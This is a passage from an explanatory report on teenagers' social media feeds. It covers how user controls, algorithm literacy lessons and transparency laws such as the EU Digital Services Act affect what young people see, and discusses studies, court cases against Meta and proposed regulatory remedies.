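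Poor design probably accounts for some of it. *TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat, and YouTube are failing kids with broken safety features* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that researchers tested 86 child safety features on these apps and found more than half of them broken, buried or missing. A lack of publicity from the companies is a less likely explanation. *Analyzing Social Media Claims regarding Youth Online Safety Features* (2025) examined 352 press releases and safety posts that they published between 2019 and 2024, although few 14-year-olds read press releases.

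Even an excellent control has little overall effect if few people use it. Suppose 2% of teenagers used a button that cut their exposure to a harmful topic by 84%, and all teenagers had started with the same exposure. Average exposure among all teenagers would fall by only 1.7%. The button could be very valuable to those who pressed it, but what the other 98% saw would still depend on the default settings.

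### When a wish and later behaviour conflict

Every control except a strict rule eventually runs into the problem that users ask for less of something and then watch it. Trattner, who studies news recommender systems, gives the example of someone who spends two weeks reading everything about a serious illness because a friend is being tested for it. The results are reassuring and both of them move on, but the feed may keep showing items about the illness because of those two weeks of reading.

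An instruction can also lose its effect over time. On the hypothetical platform that ranked videos A and B, a user's taps on "Not interested" might lead the model to predict a 2% chance that she will tap it again on B, which puts B behind A. Suppose she later watches a few similar videos to the end in disgust. If the model now predicts a 0.5% chance, the penalty shrinks from 0.40 to 0.10 and B returns to the top by 1.10 to 0.95, even before the system counts the extra viewing as interest. Her request has lapsed without anyone deciding to cancel it and without any notice to her.

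Trattner argues that an explicit pause or removal should last for its stated period unless the user deliberately ends it, so reading one article should not cancel a month's pause. A softer request to "show less" could remain adaptive, as long as the platform makes that clear. Platforms should also let people suspend one inferred interest without losing the others, and tell them what will appear instead. Under these rules, someone could block disaster videos in the feed and still search for them or read a newspaper they follow.

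The case for letting behaviour override stated preferences is that people change and rarely update their settings. A person who blocked baby videos after a miscarriage may be happily pregnant two years later and have forgotten the block. Stated preferences can also be aspirational. If someone asks for more science but skips every science video, a feed that followed the request exactly would bore them.

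These reasons justify letting requests expire, but not without telling the user. Viewing behaviour is the weakest evidence of what people want when they most need a block. Someone trying to stop gambling may ask to see no betting videos because they watch every one that appears. If the system treats that viewing as a change of mind, it acts on the impulse the person was trying to restrain.

The two errors also differ in how much harm they do. If a platform wrongly keeps a block on cooking, a user who has rediscovered cooking misses some recipes until they remember the setting, whereas someone may lose their savings if it wrongly lifts a block on betting. A platform could reasonably let what a user watches override a request to block cooking sooner than a request to block gambling, diets or self-harm, although it would have to decide which topics are sensitive and label the videos correctly.

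Asking users whether they want to see more of a topic can itself do harm. A message such as "You've been watching betting videos. Would you like to see more?" is close to an advertisement. For a sensitive topic, the platform could instead list active requests and their end dates in the settings, where users would see them when they chose to look. For cooking, a prompt in the feed would probably be harmless.

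### Whether people can have too much control

Another objection to strong controls is that people discover who they are partly through things they did not ask for. A 15-year-old who chooses their interests in advance will list the ones they already have. They may never learn that they enjoy woodworking, or that other people share a feeling they thought was theirs alone. Control could therefore make the feed fit their current interests better but give them fewer chances to change.

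The argument has some support. Wu and colleagues point out that recommendations without surprise can become monotonous and that people do not always prefer the familiar. Trattner credits recommender systems with finding reporting and ideas that people would otherwise miss. The teenagers interviewed for The Conversation wanted social media completely customised for them and scrolled past whatever did not fit, so some young people might well use strong controls to narrow their feeds.

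But an engagement-driven feed tries out different content to find what holds a person's attention, so a 15-year-old can discover an interest in extreme dieting through it as easily as one in woodworking. A feed that keeps recommending content about an interest the teenager has since rejected may also hinder self-discovery.

The objection applies more strongly to controls that allow only chosen subjects than to controls that block particular ones. A person who allows only football, cars and comedy has shut out almost everything else, while a person who blocks betting can still come across thousands of other subjects by chance. MySky's slider for popular posts and the discovery features in Wu and colleagues' mock-up let people ask for more unfamiliar material. Researchers have not followed teenagers for long enough to find out whether any of these settings changes the interests they develop.

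The control people want also depends on why they opened the app. Dong and colleagues cite research in which the control people wanted on YouTube depended on whether they had come with a specific purpose. In another experiment, SwitchTube gave people a "Focus" mode and an "Explore" mode. They felt more in control and more satisfied than with an interface built around recommendations, and their viewing fitted their goals better. Someone looking up how to fix a bicycle puncture could keep recommendations out of the way, then switch modes in the evening to browse.

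## Whether teaching people about algorithms changes what they do

A "Focus" mode only helps people who know why they might want one, and many educators think schools should teach this. The University of Bristol's *Algorithmic literacy must improve to support young people's wellbeing* says algorithm literacy is increasingly recognised as "a key factor in digital wellbeing". Programmes based on this idea assume that lessons teach people how feeds work, that this knowledge makes them judge what they see more critically, and that critical judgement changes what they do. Lessons do seem to increase knowledge, but it is much less clear that knowledge changes behaviour. In one recent American survey, young adults with more knowledge of algorithms intended to take less action.

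### What four hours of lessons can teach

*Classroom Activities and New Classroom Apps for Enhancing Children's Understanding* (Vartiainen, Pope and colleagues, 2025) tested two workshops, totalling about four hours, with 209 Finnish pupils aged 11 to 15. In the first, pairs of pupils played a game in which they worked out what an invented social media user was like from clues such as searches, music and locations. In the second, they used Somekone, a classroom app that looks like Instagram.

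*An XAI Social Media Platform for Teaching K-12 Students AI-Driven Profiling* (Pope, Kahila and colleagues, 2024) describes how Somekone works. One pupil scrolls through a feed drawn from 727 pictures while a partner watches a live log on a second device. In one example, the log shows that a pupil looked at a picture for 7.1 seconds and liked it, which gave the picture an engagement score of 3 out of 10. The partner can then watch the app build a profile of the pupil's interests and see which pictures will come next, with a reason for each. Pupils can also change the ranking rules and see on a heat map which pictures the feed has become less likely to show. The app records pupils' real clicks, but they use nicknames and pretend to be someone else, and the app deletes the data when the session ends.

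Pupils answered the same questions before the workshops and about a week afterwards.

| Pupils who | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they understood how social media collects information | 65% | 91% |
| Agreed that they knew how recommendation works | 52% | 80% |
| Agreed that they were aware of other users' effect on their recommendations | 51% | 73% |
| Described in detail the data Instagram collects | 9.8% | 30.9% |
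| Explained that the behaviour of similar users affects recommendations | 2.7% | 16.2% |

For the three self-ratings, Cohen's d, which measures a change relative to the spread of scores, was 0.63, 0.46 and 0.44. Researchers usually call 0.5 a medium effect. The written explanations improved too, but many pupils still couldn't explain what they said they were aware of. Asked how other users affect recommendations, 36% gave no answer or an irrelevant or wrong one, down from 57%. Some of these pupils may have known more than they wrote, since most answers were only a sentence or two long.

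The study had no comparison class, and the pupils had taken part in the same team's lessons a year earlier. Answering the questions once may also have made the second attempt easier. Still, most adolescents in other studies failed to mention the role of similar users, and few pupils would have worked it out in a few weeks without being taught. The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *How AI shapes your feed* adds that the gains were generally still evident six months later, most clearly in knowledge of what data the platforms collect.

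### Exploring a real viewing history

Somekone uses data from a single lesson, in which students click on pictures that adults have vetted. In *Interactive visualizations for adolescents to understand and challenge algorithmic profiling*, Kondo, Dunnell and colleagues (2025) instead had 27 adolescents aged 12 to 16 explore their own viewing histories with a tool called Algorithmic Mirror.

Participants first downloaded their records from YouTube, TikTok or Netflix. The software looked up a description of each video, and a language model rewrote the descriptions as short summaries in a similar style. Without this step, videos clustered by platform, because a Netflix synopsis is written very differently from a string of TikTok hashtags. Another model turned each summary into a long list of numbers. Videos on similar subjects got similar lists. The software then reduced each list to a position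 on a flat map, where each video appeared as a dot near related videos. The map coloured the dots by platform and labelled the main topics. Participants could zoom in on single videos or move a slider to see how their interests changed over the years.

The histories held between 100 and 60,000 videos, and some went back to when the participant was four or five. This surprised many participants, some of whom had assumed that platforms kept data for only a couple of years. Many could not remember watching the videos on their map. One found a cluster labelled "writing assistance" and worked out that it probably came from adverts for Grammarly, a writing tool. Another had watched videos about performance pressure in K-pop, and noted that an observer might wrongly conclude they were nervous about their own performance.

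The teenagers interviewed for The Conversation had dismissed mismatches like these as glitches, but some of Kondo and colleagues' participants looked for a cause when a researcher beside them asked why a topic was there.

Participants could also have learned something false. The map shows how the researchers' software grouped the videos, which may differ from how TikTok or YouTube profiles the same person. A 12-year-old who disliked the piano saw it on the map and said, "maybe they thought that I would like piano", apparently meaning the platform. Some participants became worried that platforms were sharing their data with one another, but the researchers had merged the histories themselves, so the map is no evidence of sharing. Only nine participants had uploaded data from more than one platform.

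Almost all the participants said they were more aware of how much data platforms collect. But they had also spent an hour with researchers who asked whether anything surprised them, and the study had no control group. Another group might have said the same after an hour's conversation without the map, or with a stranger's map. Kondo and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone used social media differently afterwards.

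They argue that what people learn from simulations stays abstract and is hard to apply to their own feeds. This is plausible, but they did not compare real histories with invented ones. Somekone, a simulator, can explain its recommendations accurately because its developers know exactly why it recommends a picture. Pupils can also change one rule and see the result, which they can't do on TikTok. A class could learn the mechanism on Somekone and then look for signs of it in their own histories, although some participants waited weeks for a platform to send their data.

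CHAITok, an Android app that resembles TikTok, lets children control which of their data it uses. In *CHAITok* (2024), a study from the Oxford Martin Programme on Ethical Web and Data Architectures, 109 children aged 10 to 13 tried the app in groups at school for about an hour, and most felt safer, more empowered and more respected. The app was a prototype, and the children then went back to apps without its controls. Since even placebo controls can make people feel in charge, the result can't show that the children gained any effective control.

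### Knowing more and intending to do less

*When knowing more means doing less* (Chung, 2025) surveyed 348 Americans aged 18 to 25 in May 2025 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how aware they were of 16 statements about algorithms, for example that platforms use them to encourage clicking. These ratings measure how aware people say they are more than what they would know if tested.

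Chung compared these scores with four other answers. The correlations below are unadjusted. The regression coefficients control for age, gender, income, education, ethnicity, politics and social media use. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Answer | Correlation with awareness and knowledge | Regression coefficient (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in social media content | −0.40* | −0.438* (0.073) |
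| Belief that the feed shows diverse views | −0.20* | −0.114 (0.076) |
| Intention to correct misinformation | −0.23* | −0.172* (0.081) |
| Intention to seek other perspectives | −0.08 | 0.062 (0.069) |

The coefficients appear to be in scale points, so a person who scored one point higher on awareness trusted content about 0.44 points less. People who run literacy programmes hope for this result, but the survey did not check how reliable each person's feed was, so it cannot show whether that trust was better calibrated.

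The finding on misinformation is in the opposite direction and much weaker. Its margin of error runs from about −0.33 to −0.01, so the true link could be close to nothing. On the same scale as the correlations, the coefficient is about −0.11, roughly half the simple correlation of −0.23. It may be smaller partly because frequent users of social media scored lower on awareness but were more willing to correct misinformation. Some of the apparent effect of knowledge could therefore come from spending less time on social media.

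Whether knowledge is linked to seeking opposing views depends on the statistical model. Neither the correlation nor the regression shows a significant link. Chung relies mainly on a structural equation model, which estimates several relationships at once and allows for measurement error. In that model, people with more knowledge were less inclined to seek opposing views. The link was indirect. People who knew more thought they saw less variety in their feeds, and those who thought so were less keen to look for it. The simple correlations for these two steps are −0.20 and 0.40, which multiply to −0.08. An effect that small is easy to miss in a test of only the overall link between knowledge and seeking opposing views.

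None of these models can show causation. Chung surveyed each person only once, did not register the analysis in advance and warns against reading the paths as causal. For instance, people who already distrust social media may read more about algorithms. The survey also asked about intentions, which people don't always act on.

### Algorithmic cynicism

Chung suggests that people who understand algorithms may stop trying to influence them because they feel nothing they do will make a difference. Chung calls this algorithmic cynicism, after "privacy cynicism", an earlier term for worrying about your data but giving up on protecting it. The idea fits the Irish teenagers' sense of powerlessness. But Chung did not measure cynicism, so it is only a possible explanation for the survey's results.

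That caution is easily lost in retelling. The Berkman Klein Center's *Trapped by what they know* (2025) reports that people with a stronger understanding of algorithms were "less likely to correct misinformation" and calls this "algorithmic cynicism". The survey had measured only their intention to correct misinformation.

Some respondents may have had a better reason than cynicism for holding back. On a feed that rewards comments, a comment pointing out that a video is false may help spread it, so someone who understands this might keep quiet on purpose. Chung averaged four ways of responding to misinformation: commenting on the post, sharing information that refutes it, sharing information about the harm it does, and reporting it to the platform. Separate results for each would help distinguish cynics from strategic users, because a cynic would be less inclined to comment and to report,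 whereas a strategic user would comment less but report just as often.

Similarly, the questions about other perspectives were about what people do when using social media. A person who thinks their feed is narrow might sensibly look for other opinions in a newspaper, and Chung recommends encouraging young people to do this.

An earlier survey by the same lead author found the opposite on misinformation. *The algorithmic knowledge gap within and between countries* (Chung and Wihbey, 2024) surveyed 5,432 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Mexico in 2021. In all four countries, people who knew more about algorithms had stronger intentions to act against misinformation. That survey tested knowledge with nine yes-or-no questions and covered a wider range of ages. Either difference could explain the reversal, as could four more years of experience with social media.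 Analysing only the Americans aged 18 to 25 in the 2021 data would be a simple way to check whether age explains it. The two surveys don't support a general claim that knowledge makes people either more or less active.

### Few trials, and none yet on behaviour in the feed

Schools could settle much of this by teaching some classes about feeds and not others, then comparing what the pupils do, but few researchers seem to have tried. Ballestar's *Digital Literacy and Well-Being* (2025) is the registered plan for a randomised trial in Spain, in which pupils aged 12 to 17 attend three or four one-hour workshops on social media and algorithms. The trial is meant to test whether the workshops lead to healthier behaviour online, but the plan contains no results. Gui (2023) reports a randomised trial of a course for teachers of 10th-grade pupils, but the course covered screen time and conscious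 use of mobile devices, so pupils could have changed their habits without learning how a feed ranks videos.

A good trial would have to be fairly large. Researchers usually assign whole classes or schools to a lesson because pupils talk to each other, and classmates tend to be similar. If differences between classes accounted for a tenth of the variation in scores, the 209 Finnish pupils in 12 classes would provide only about as much information as 79 pupils chosen independently.

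The researchers would also need to measure behaviour without relying on pupils' own accounts. They could ask every pupil to choose a topic they wanted to see less of, wait a month and compare viewing histories that the pupils agreed to donate. If the topic declined more among pupils who had taken the lessons, the lessons would have increased their effective control and not only their confidence.

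The evidence so far suggests that people often don't use what they know about algorithms. Most adolescents in the German survey knew they could influence algorithms, but they most often just scrolled on. Revealing Reality's *Under the influence* describes lessons that the British research company designed with the PSHE Association, which supports teachers of personal, social and health education. After interviews and diary tasks with 20 young people, the company concluded that children who know how to think critically don't always do so in their feeds. This is understandable, because at home the next video appears within seconds and there is no teacher asking questions about each post.

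However, most of the Facebook users who answered the FeedVis follow-up said they had started trying to influence their feeds, perhaps because the missing posts came from people they cared about. Pupils probably have less reason to act after a lesson about an invented user.

The content of lessons may matter as well. EACEA's *Media literacy and safe use of new media*, a guide to national policies in Europe, says that Finnish schools develop media literacy through each subject, including history, visual arts and health education. Yet before the workshops, more than half the Finnish pupils could not say how other users affect recommendations, perhaps because media education has traditionally taught children more about judging content than about how software selects it. In the United States, almost 40% of Chung's respondents said they had learned little or nothing about social media algorithms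 at secondary school.

*How to Train Your Algorithm*, a lesson plan from the Canadian organisation MediaSmarts, teaches pupils what a recommendation system is designed to maximise and how it uses implicit signals. Pupils then find privacy settings and customise an app's recommendations. Practising these steps in class seems more likely to change behaviour than explanation alone, but a trial would have to confirm this.

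### Who should have to deal with the feed

Another objection to literacy programmes is that they shift responsibility from companies to users. A lesson can teach a girl not to write angry comments under videos she hates, but the company chose to count comments in a video's favour, and it could quickly change how much they count for everyone. If lessons become the main response to harmful feeds, the girl has to work around the company's choice every day, and adults may blame her when she fails. Lessons also favour people who already have the time, confidence and education to learn.

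Some of Kondo and colleagues' participants recognized that they had little control over their data. A 15-year-old said there were so many data points that it was "almost impossible" to pick out the ones to keep private. A 12-year-old said that platforms take lots of information and "I can't really control that". Knowing more about data collection would not have given either of them a way to stop it.

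Educators reply that literacy can help people demand changes from companies as well as cope with their products. At the end of the Finnish workshops, pupils wrote to decision-makers about tracking, profiling and recommendation, and suggested changes. Gagrčin and colleagues also describe how algorithm literacy can help citizens argue for regulation and contest unfair practices.

This is a good answer to the objection that literacy must put the burden on individuals, but it depends on what a lesson contains. A lesson that teaches only privacy settings and self-control leaves out the company's choices. Writing a letter in class is an assigned task, so it can't show that pupils will take part in public debate later, and Vartiainen and colleagues did not measure whether they did.

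The objection is therefore strongest when governments or companies offer lessons instead of changing the feed. Few of the researchers cited here propose that. Chung wants stricter regulation of technology companies alongside better teaching, and Kondo and colleagues call for rules that would let children see and influence their profiles.

Regulation doesn't remove the need for teaching either. According to Media and Learning, Australia's ban on social media for children under 16, in force since December 2025, makes platforms responsible for compliance. Critics argue that restricting access does little to build critical skills. A teenager who opens a first account at 16 may be better able to handle it than a younger child, but will still have to learn how a feed responds to what they do.

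## What the evidence implies for transparency duties

Some governments have tried to make it easier for users to learn how their feeds work by requiring platforms to explain them. Most of these laws specify what a company must publish or offer. But a user benefits only after finding the explanation, understanding it, drawing a correct conclusion from it, acting on it and seeing the feed change. A company can therefore comply fully while hardly anyone's feed changes.

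### What the laws require

Reviglio and Fabbri (2024) describe the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) as the first supranational regulation on the transparency and controllability of recommender systems. Article 27, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires platforms' terms and conditions to set out the "main parameters" of these systems in "plain and intelligible language". Platforms must give the most significant criteria, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options users have for changing them. Platforms don't have to list every parameter, according to *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields.

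According to *The effect of the Digital Services Act (DSA) on recommender systems* (2021), an earlier draft would have required platforms to disclose the optimisation objective and the relative weight of each parameter. Under the final text, the hypothetical platform that ranked videos A and B could probably comply by listing comments as an important criterion because they show strong interest, without revealing how much more they count than likes or finished views.

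Article 27 does not require platforms to give users any control. *Contesting personalized recommender systems* (2024) points out that platforms must make their options easy to reach only if they have some. Article 38 partly fills this gap by requiring the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one feed that does not use profiling. That feed could, for example, be chronological or show the most popular posts.

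Article 28 requires a high level of privacy, safety and security for minors. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission advised platforms to rely more on minors' explicit signals than on their behaviour, and to let them reset their feeds. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission uses them when it judges compliance. Article 14 requires terms that minors can understand, but only from services aimed mainly at minors or used mainly by them. A platform with hundreds of millions of adult users can argue that this requirement does not apply to it.

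American legislators have mostly restricted feeds for minors rather than requiring explanations. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Fixing the Feeds* (2025) counted more than 75 state and federal bills on the design of algorithms since 2023, over a dozen of which had become law by April 2025. New York and California passed laws in 2024 against giving under-18s an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. Both laws define this as a feed based on information about the user or the user's device (Diab, 2024, *The Case for Mandating Finer-Grained Control Over Social Media Algorithms*). A platform may therefore still use an algorithm to choose which posts a child sees, as long as it doesn't personalise them. In September 2025 a federal appeals court left most of California's law in place, and New York's attorney general proposed the detailed rules that New York's ban depends on.

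Minnesota's Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act, passed in 2024 and effective from July 2025, focuses more on disclosure. Platforms must publish information about how they assess the quality of content and account for users' preferences, and about their larger experiments on users. Engineers learn how a feed behaves mainly from such experiments, so information about them could be more informative than a list of parameters. But researchers and journalists are much more likely to read these disclosures than ordinary users are.

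China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, combine explanation with user control. Companies must tell users that they recommend content by algorithm and publish the algorithm's basic principles, purposes and main workings. They must also let users delete the tags that describe them and switch off personalised recommendations. The same rules require companies to promote officially approved values.

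The biggest recent change for American teenagers came from a lawsuit. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and over $1 billion more to Texas. The states had accused Meta of encouraging excessive use among young people and misleading the public. According to OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026), Meta must offer young users a feed that is not personalised and bring in an independent auditor who can talk to the attorneys general. It also must not make misleading statements about its safety features. A federal judge signed the judgment on 26 August 2026. According to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), it took effect the next day and gave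 Meta six months to make the product changes, so teenagers may not have all of them until late February 2027.

### From a disclosure to a different feed

| Duty | Step it mainly helps with | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Main parameters in the terms (DSA, Article 27) | Understanding | Few people read the terms |
| Options that are easy to reach (DSA, Article 27) | Finding and acting | The platform may offer no options |
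| A feed without personalisation (DSA, Article 38; China; Meta settlement) | Acting | Most people may never switch |
| No personalised feed for minors without consent (New York, California) | Seeing an effect, with no effort by the child | Parents may consent, and the replacement may be no better |
| Information about experiments (Minnesota) | Understanding, mostly by outsiders | Users are unlikely to see it |

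Users first have to find the explanation, and help pages and similar documents were the hardest explanations to reach in Guo and Wei's inventory. *Contesting personalized recommender systems* recommends regular reminders instead, because people rarely read terms of use.

People who do find the terms may learn little from them. The Knight-Georgetown Institute found that platforms' Article 27 disclosures give limited information about which data matter most. None of the disclosures described both all the relevant data sources and how the company judges whether the system is succeeding. The law also sets a standard for the wording but not for what readers learn, even though experiments with other recommenders show that people can feel informed by an explanation that leaves out how the system works.

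None of these duties clearly covers the reason a platform gives for a single recommendation. TikTok could describe its main parameters accurately in its terms and still give "commented on similar videos" as the reason for a recommendation to an account that had never commented. The DSA's annual audits would catch this only if auditors compared explanations with actual recommendations. The Meta settlement forbids misleading statements, but only about safety features.

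A rough calculation with invented figures shows how quickly people can drop out. Suppose 1,000 people want fewer videos like B. One in ten finds the explanation, half of those understand it, and four in five of those who understand it get a true account. Half of those then change a setting, which works for three-quarters of them. That leaves 15 people with the feed they wanted (1,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75). If everyone who found the explanation understood it, the number would rise to 30. If the platform turned the setting on for everybody, it would rise to 750. Whatever the real figures are, clearer wording, the usual remedy, can help only the people who find the explanation.

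### The Dutch case against Meta

The clearest court test of these duties so far was brought by a digital rights group, Bits of Freedom, rather than a regulator. It sued Meta in the Netherlands in September 2025, shortly before a national election. Facebook and Instagram already had feeds without profiling, but the apps switched people back to a profiled feed whenever they started a new session or moved between sections (Fabbri, 2026, *Ineffective by design*). On 2 October, the Amsterdam District Court found Meta in breach of Articles 27 and 38. The judge reasoned that people who move between sections have not chosen to give up the setting, and that having to choose repeatedly leads to "choice fatigue".

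The court ordered Meta to preserve Dutch users' choices and make the option easy to reach. Meta said the changes would take at least six to twelve months. It later told the appeal court that it had made them on 6 January 2026, 96 days after the ruling, although about 4% of users would have to wait until mid-March.

In March the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million (*Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom*, 2026). At €100,000 a day, Meta would have reached the old limit in 50 days, which the judges considered too weak an incentive. Meta had by then stopped contesting the breach in this appeal, but said it would contest it in separate proceedings. It has since gone to the Dutch Supreme Court, and Fabbri notes that a win there could bring back the old design.

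The order matters because it concerns effective control. Meta had complied with Article 38 to the extent of offering the option, but users could not make their choice last. The case also exposed two weaknesses that other platforms could exploit. Bits of Freedom argued that Instagram users would not realise that a small "v" beside "For You" opens a menu with the feed without profiling. The judges disagreed because the symbol is common. They may be right, but a short test with ordinary users would have been better evidence than their impression. Bits of Freedom also complained that this feed lacked essential functions, but the court did not rule on the complaint because the group had not attached a claim to it. A platform could therefore respect people's choice of feed but make that feed unpleasant to use.

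### Regulators and design

Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, supervises Meta because the company has its European base there. On 5 May 2026, the regulator announced that it would examine whether manipulative design keeps people from choosing a feed without profiling (Coimisiún na Meán, *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram*, 2026). Bits of Freedom and other groups had complained to it 13 months earlier, according to EDRi's *Ireland investigates Meta for breaching the DSA* (2026). Meta denies any breach. If the regulator finds one, the company could have to pay up to 6% of its global turnover, Carolan (2026) reports in *Ireland Moves Deeper into DSA Oversight with New Meta Dark Patterns Probe*.

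The European Commission has focused on features that may encourage compulsive use. Its preliminary findings against TikTok in February 2026 concerned infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU urges TikTok to change ‘addictive’ design* (2026). The Commission made similar criticisms of Meta in July in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026). It wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and to make its recommendations less dependent on engagement.

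These cases don't depend on whether anyone understands the feed. Matheson's *EU Commission finds platforms addictive design breaches DSA* reports that the Commission doubted whether TikTok's screen-time and parental tools effectively reduced the risks, which is unsurprising because so few minors use such tools. Preliminary findings are not decisions, however, and companies can reply to them. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) describes the legal basis of the findings against Meta as contestable.

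By July 2026 the Commission had not explained how platforms should meet Article 27's requirement for accessible options, according to Fabbri. In August 2025, two years after the DSA began to apply to the largest platforms, the Commission was still looking for outside experts to help it find out how often people use those options.

### What 30 users wanted to know

In *This is Transparency to Me*, Luria (2022) asked 30 social media users what a report on recommendation algorithms should contain. They ranked cards with questions such as who benefits from automated feeds, sketched their own reports and read extracts from real privacy policies. Sixteen of them later discussed mock-ups based on the first round.

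Participants cared most about what personal data platforms collect and infer, why platforms need it, and what they exchange with other companies. Participants also wanted to know what they could and could not change. Most had little interest in the system's goals, who benefits from it or the technical details. They assumed they knew the goals, and one dismissed the question of who benefits with "I already know that."

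Article 27 meets some of these wishes. It covers the options people have but not their limits. Participants also wanted a general description with a concrete example, such as a recommendation that appeared because they followed a particular brand. In Wang's later experiments, this kind of combination produced the best understanding. The law requires a general description in the terms and conditions, where an example from the reader's own feed would be hard to provide.

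People don't always ask for the information that would help them most. A user may know that a platform wants to make money but not guess that it rewards angry comments, and so may overlook the one fact that would change her behaviour. Luria suggests stating incentives briefly and supporting the statement with practical information about how the system works.

Luria's participants were also not very worried about posts the software hid from them, whereas many FeedVis users were upset when they saw such posts. This may be because FeedVis showed them hidden posts by people they knew. Surveys of what users want to know can therefore miss things they would care about if they saw them. Luria's participants came from an online research platform and rated their technical orientation at an average of 5.6 out of 7, so other people might need more basic information.

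### How many people would switch off personalisation

A right to a feed without profiling helps only people who use it. *Contesting personalized recommender systems* reports a survey from October and November 2022 in which 6,217 people in Brazil, Germany, Japan, South Korea, the UK and the US chose the kind of recommendations they would prefer.

| Recommendations | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
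| Based on what they had watched or read before | 37.8% |
| Based on the choices of similar users | 18.1% |
| Random | 19.4% |
| Don't know | 24.7% |

The 19.4% may be a poor guide to how many people would use the feed that Article 38 guarantees. A random selection of posts sounds much less appealing than the latest posts from friends, so the survey may underestimate demand for a chronological feed. But people who express a preference in a survey may not look for the setting, or may switch back after trying it.

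People who were more aware of recommendation algorithms were more likely to choose the random feed. The odds ratio was 1.17, which means that each extra point on the five-point awareness scale went with odds 1.17 times as high. Among those who stated a preference, 25.7% chose random. For someone with that chance, one more point of awareness would correspond to a chance of about 29%. One more point of liking recommendations, with an odds ratio of 0.43, would correspond to about 13%. (The paper's results section describes the link with attitudes the wrong way round, but its discussion has it right.)

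The researchers see the link with awareness as a reason to improve transparency and algorithm literacy. But the link is small, and a one-time survey can't show that informing people would make them switch. How much people like recommendations seems to matter much more. If most of them know what the alternative is and still prefer a personalised feed, low use of the alternative doesn't mean the law has failed. The quarter who didn't know what they wanted are a better reason for concern.

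### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy audits | False or misleading reasons | Auditors need the platform's ranking data |
| Comprehension tests | Explanations that reassure without informing | Someone must establish the right answers |
| Explanations written for minors | Wording and examples meant for adults | Better wording may not change behaviour |
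| Binding controls | Requests that lapse or do little | Only people who use them benefit |
| Safer defaults | People who never open the settings | Someone must decide what is safer |
| Data access for researchers | Lack of independent evidence | Privacy risks and slow results |

Accuracy should come before clarity, because a false explanation will mislead more people if it is clear and prominent. A regulator could obtain the ranking data for a random sample of recommendations. Auditors could then remove the stated reason from each calculation and check whether the order changed. For video B, "You like similar videos" would fail this test, and a reason that mentioned comments would pass. With a sample of 1,000, the auditors could measure an error rate like TikTok's 34% to within about three percentage points, and they could publish the rate without revealing any weights.

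Comprehension tests would make "plain and intelligible" measurable, because a platform would have to show that its explanation helps readers predict what their feed will show. It would have to test explanations for minors with minors. The German and Dutch research suggests that these explanations should tell minors that people at the company choose what the algorithm rewards, and that strangers' behaviour affects what they see. However, there is little evidence that a better explanation alone would change what teenagers do.

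A duty to offer controls should specify what the controls must achieve. The Dutch order did this by requiring users' choices to last. Lawmakers could also require platforms to offer the lasting topic blocks that Trattner proposes and to tell users how much of a blocked topic still got through. Kaplan and colleagues' cloned accounts show that outsiders can check such effects, at least on TikTok. Diab would go further by requiring platforms to offer finer control over what their algorithms select, or a choice of algorithms from other companies. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* recommends presenting controls at useful moments, such as at sign-up, because people seldom use existing ones.

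Defaults affect even people who don't use the controls. European lawmakers considered a proposal to allow personalised feeds only for people who opted in, but it failed, and they settled for the option in Article 38. An opt-in rule would have protected people who never change their settings, but more than half the respondents in the six-country survey wanted personalised recommendations and would have had to ask for them.

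*Better Feeds* (2025), a report by experts convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, suggests keeping personalisation but changing the purpose of the default feed. Platforms would design feeds for "long-term user value", meaning the preferences people hold on reflection. Minors would get such a feed by default, and other users would have a choice of feeds, including at least one of this kind. Where the law allows, the report would make it the default for everyone. Platforms would also publish all their data sources and the weight of each, how they measure long-term value, and the measures they use to judge their product teams. The team measures could be especially revealing, because staff who earn bonuses for raising engagement have good reason to design for it.

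To check the results, the proposal would also have each platform exempt a group of users from design changes every year, for at least 12 months, and compare them with everyone else. If a platform stopped sending annoying notifications, people might spend less time on the app at first, and the change would look like a failure in a two-week test. After a year, they might be more satisfied and more likely to have stayed. Independent auditors would check the combined results before publication. According to *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, most platforms don't run such comparisons for longer than three months, and small ones may have too few users to spare.

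Users don't have to find or understand anything for this approach to work. Its weakness is that somebody has to define long-term value. If the company chose the measure, it might pick general satisfaction, which even placebo controls may be able to raise. It would be harder to improve users' answers to questions about regret, lost sleep or failed attempts to avoid a topic just by reassuring them.

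None of this can work for long without data from inside the platforms. *Regulating high-reach AI* notes that platforms' strict terms of service have hampered independent research. Article 40 of the DSA lets vetted researchers request data from the largest platforms, and a Verfassungsblog (2023) article argues that auditors could draw on the researchers' findings. Researchers could also use this access to repeat the audit of TikTok's explanations with real users' recommendations. The Meta settlement sets up a foundation to study teenagers' well-being online, according to Scientific American.

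### The case against mandates

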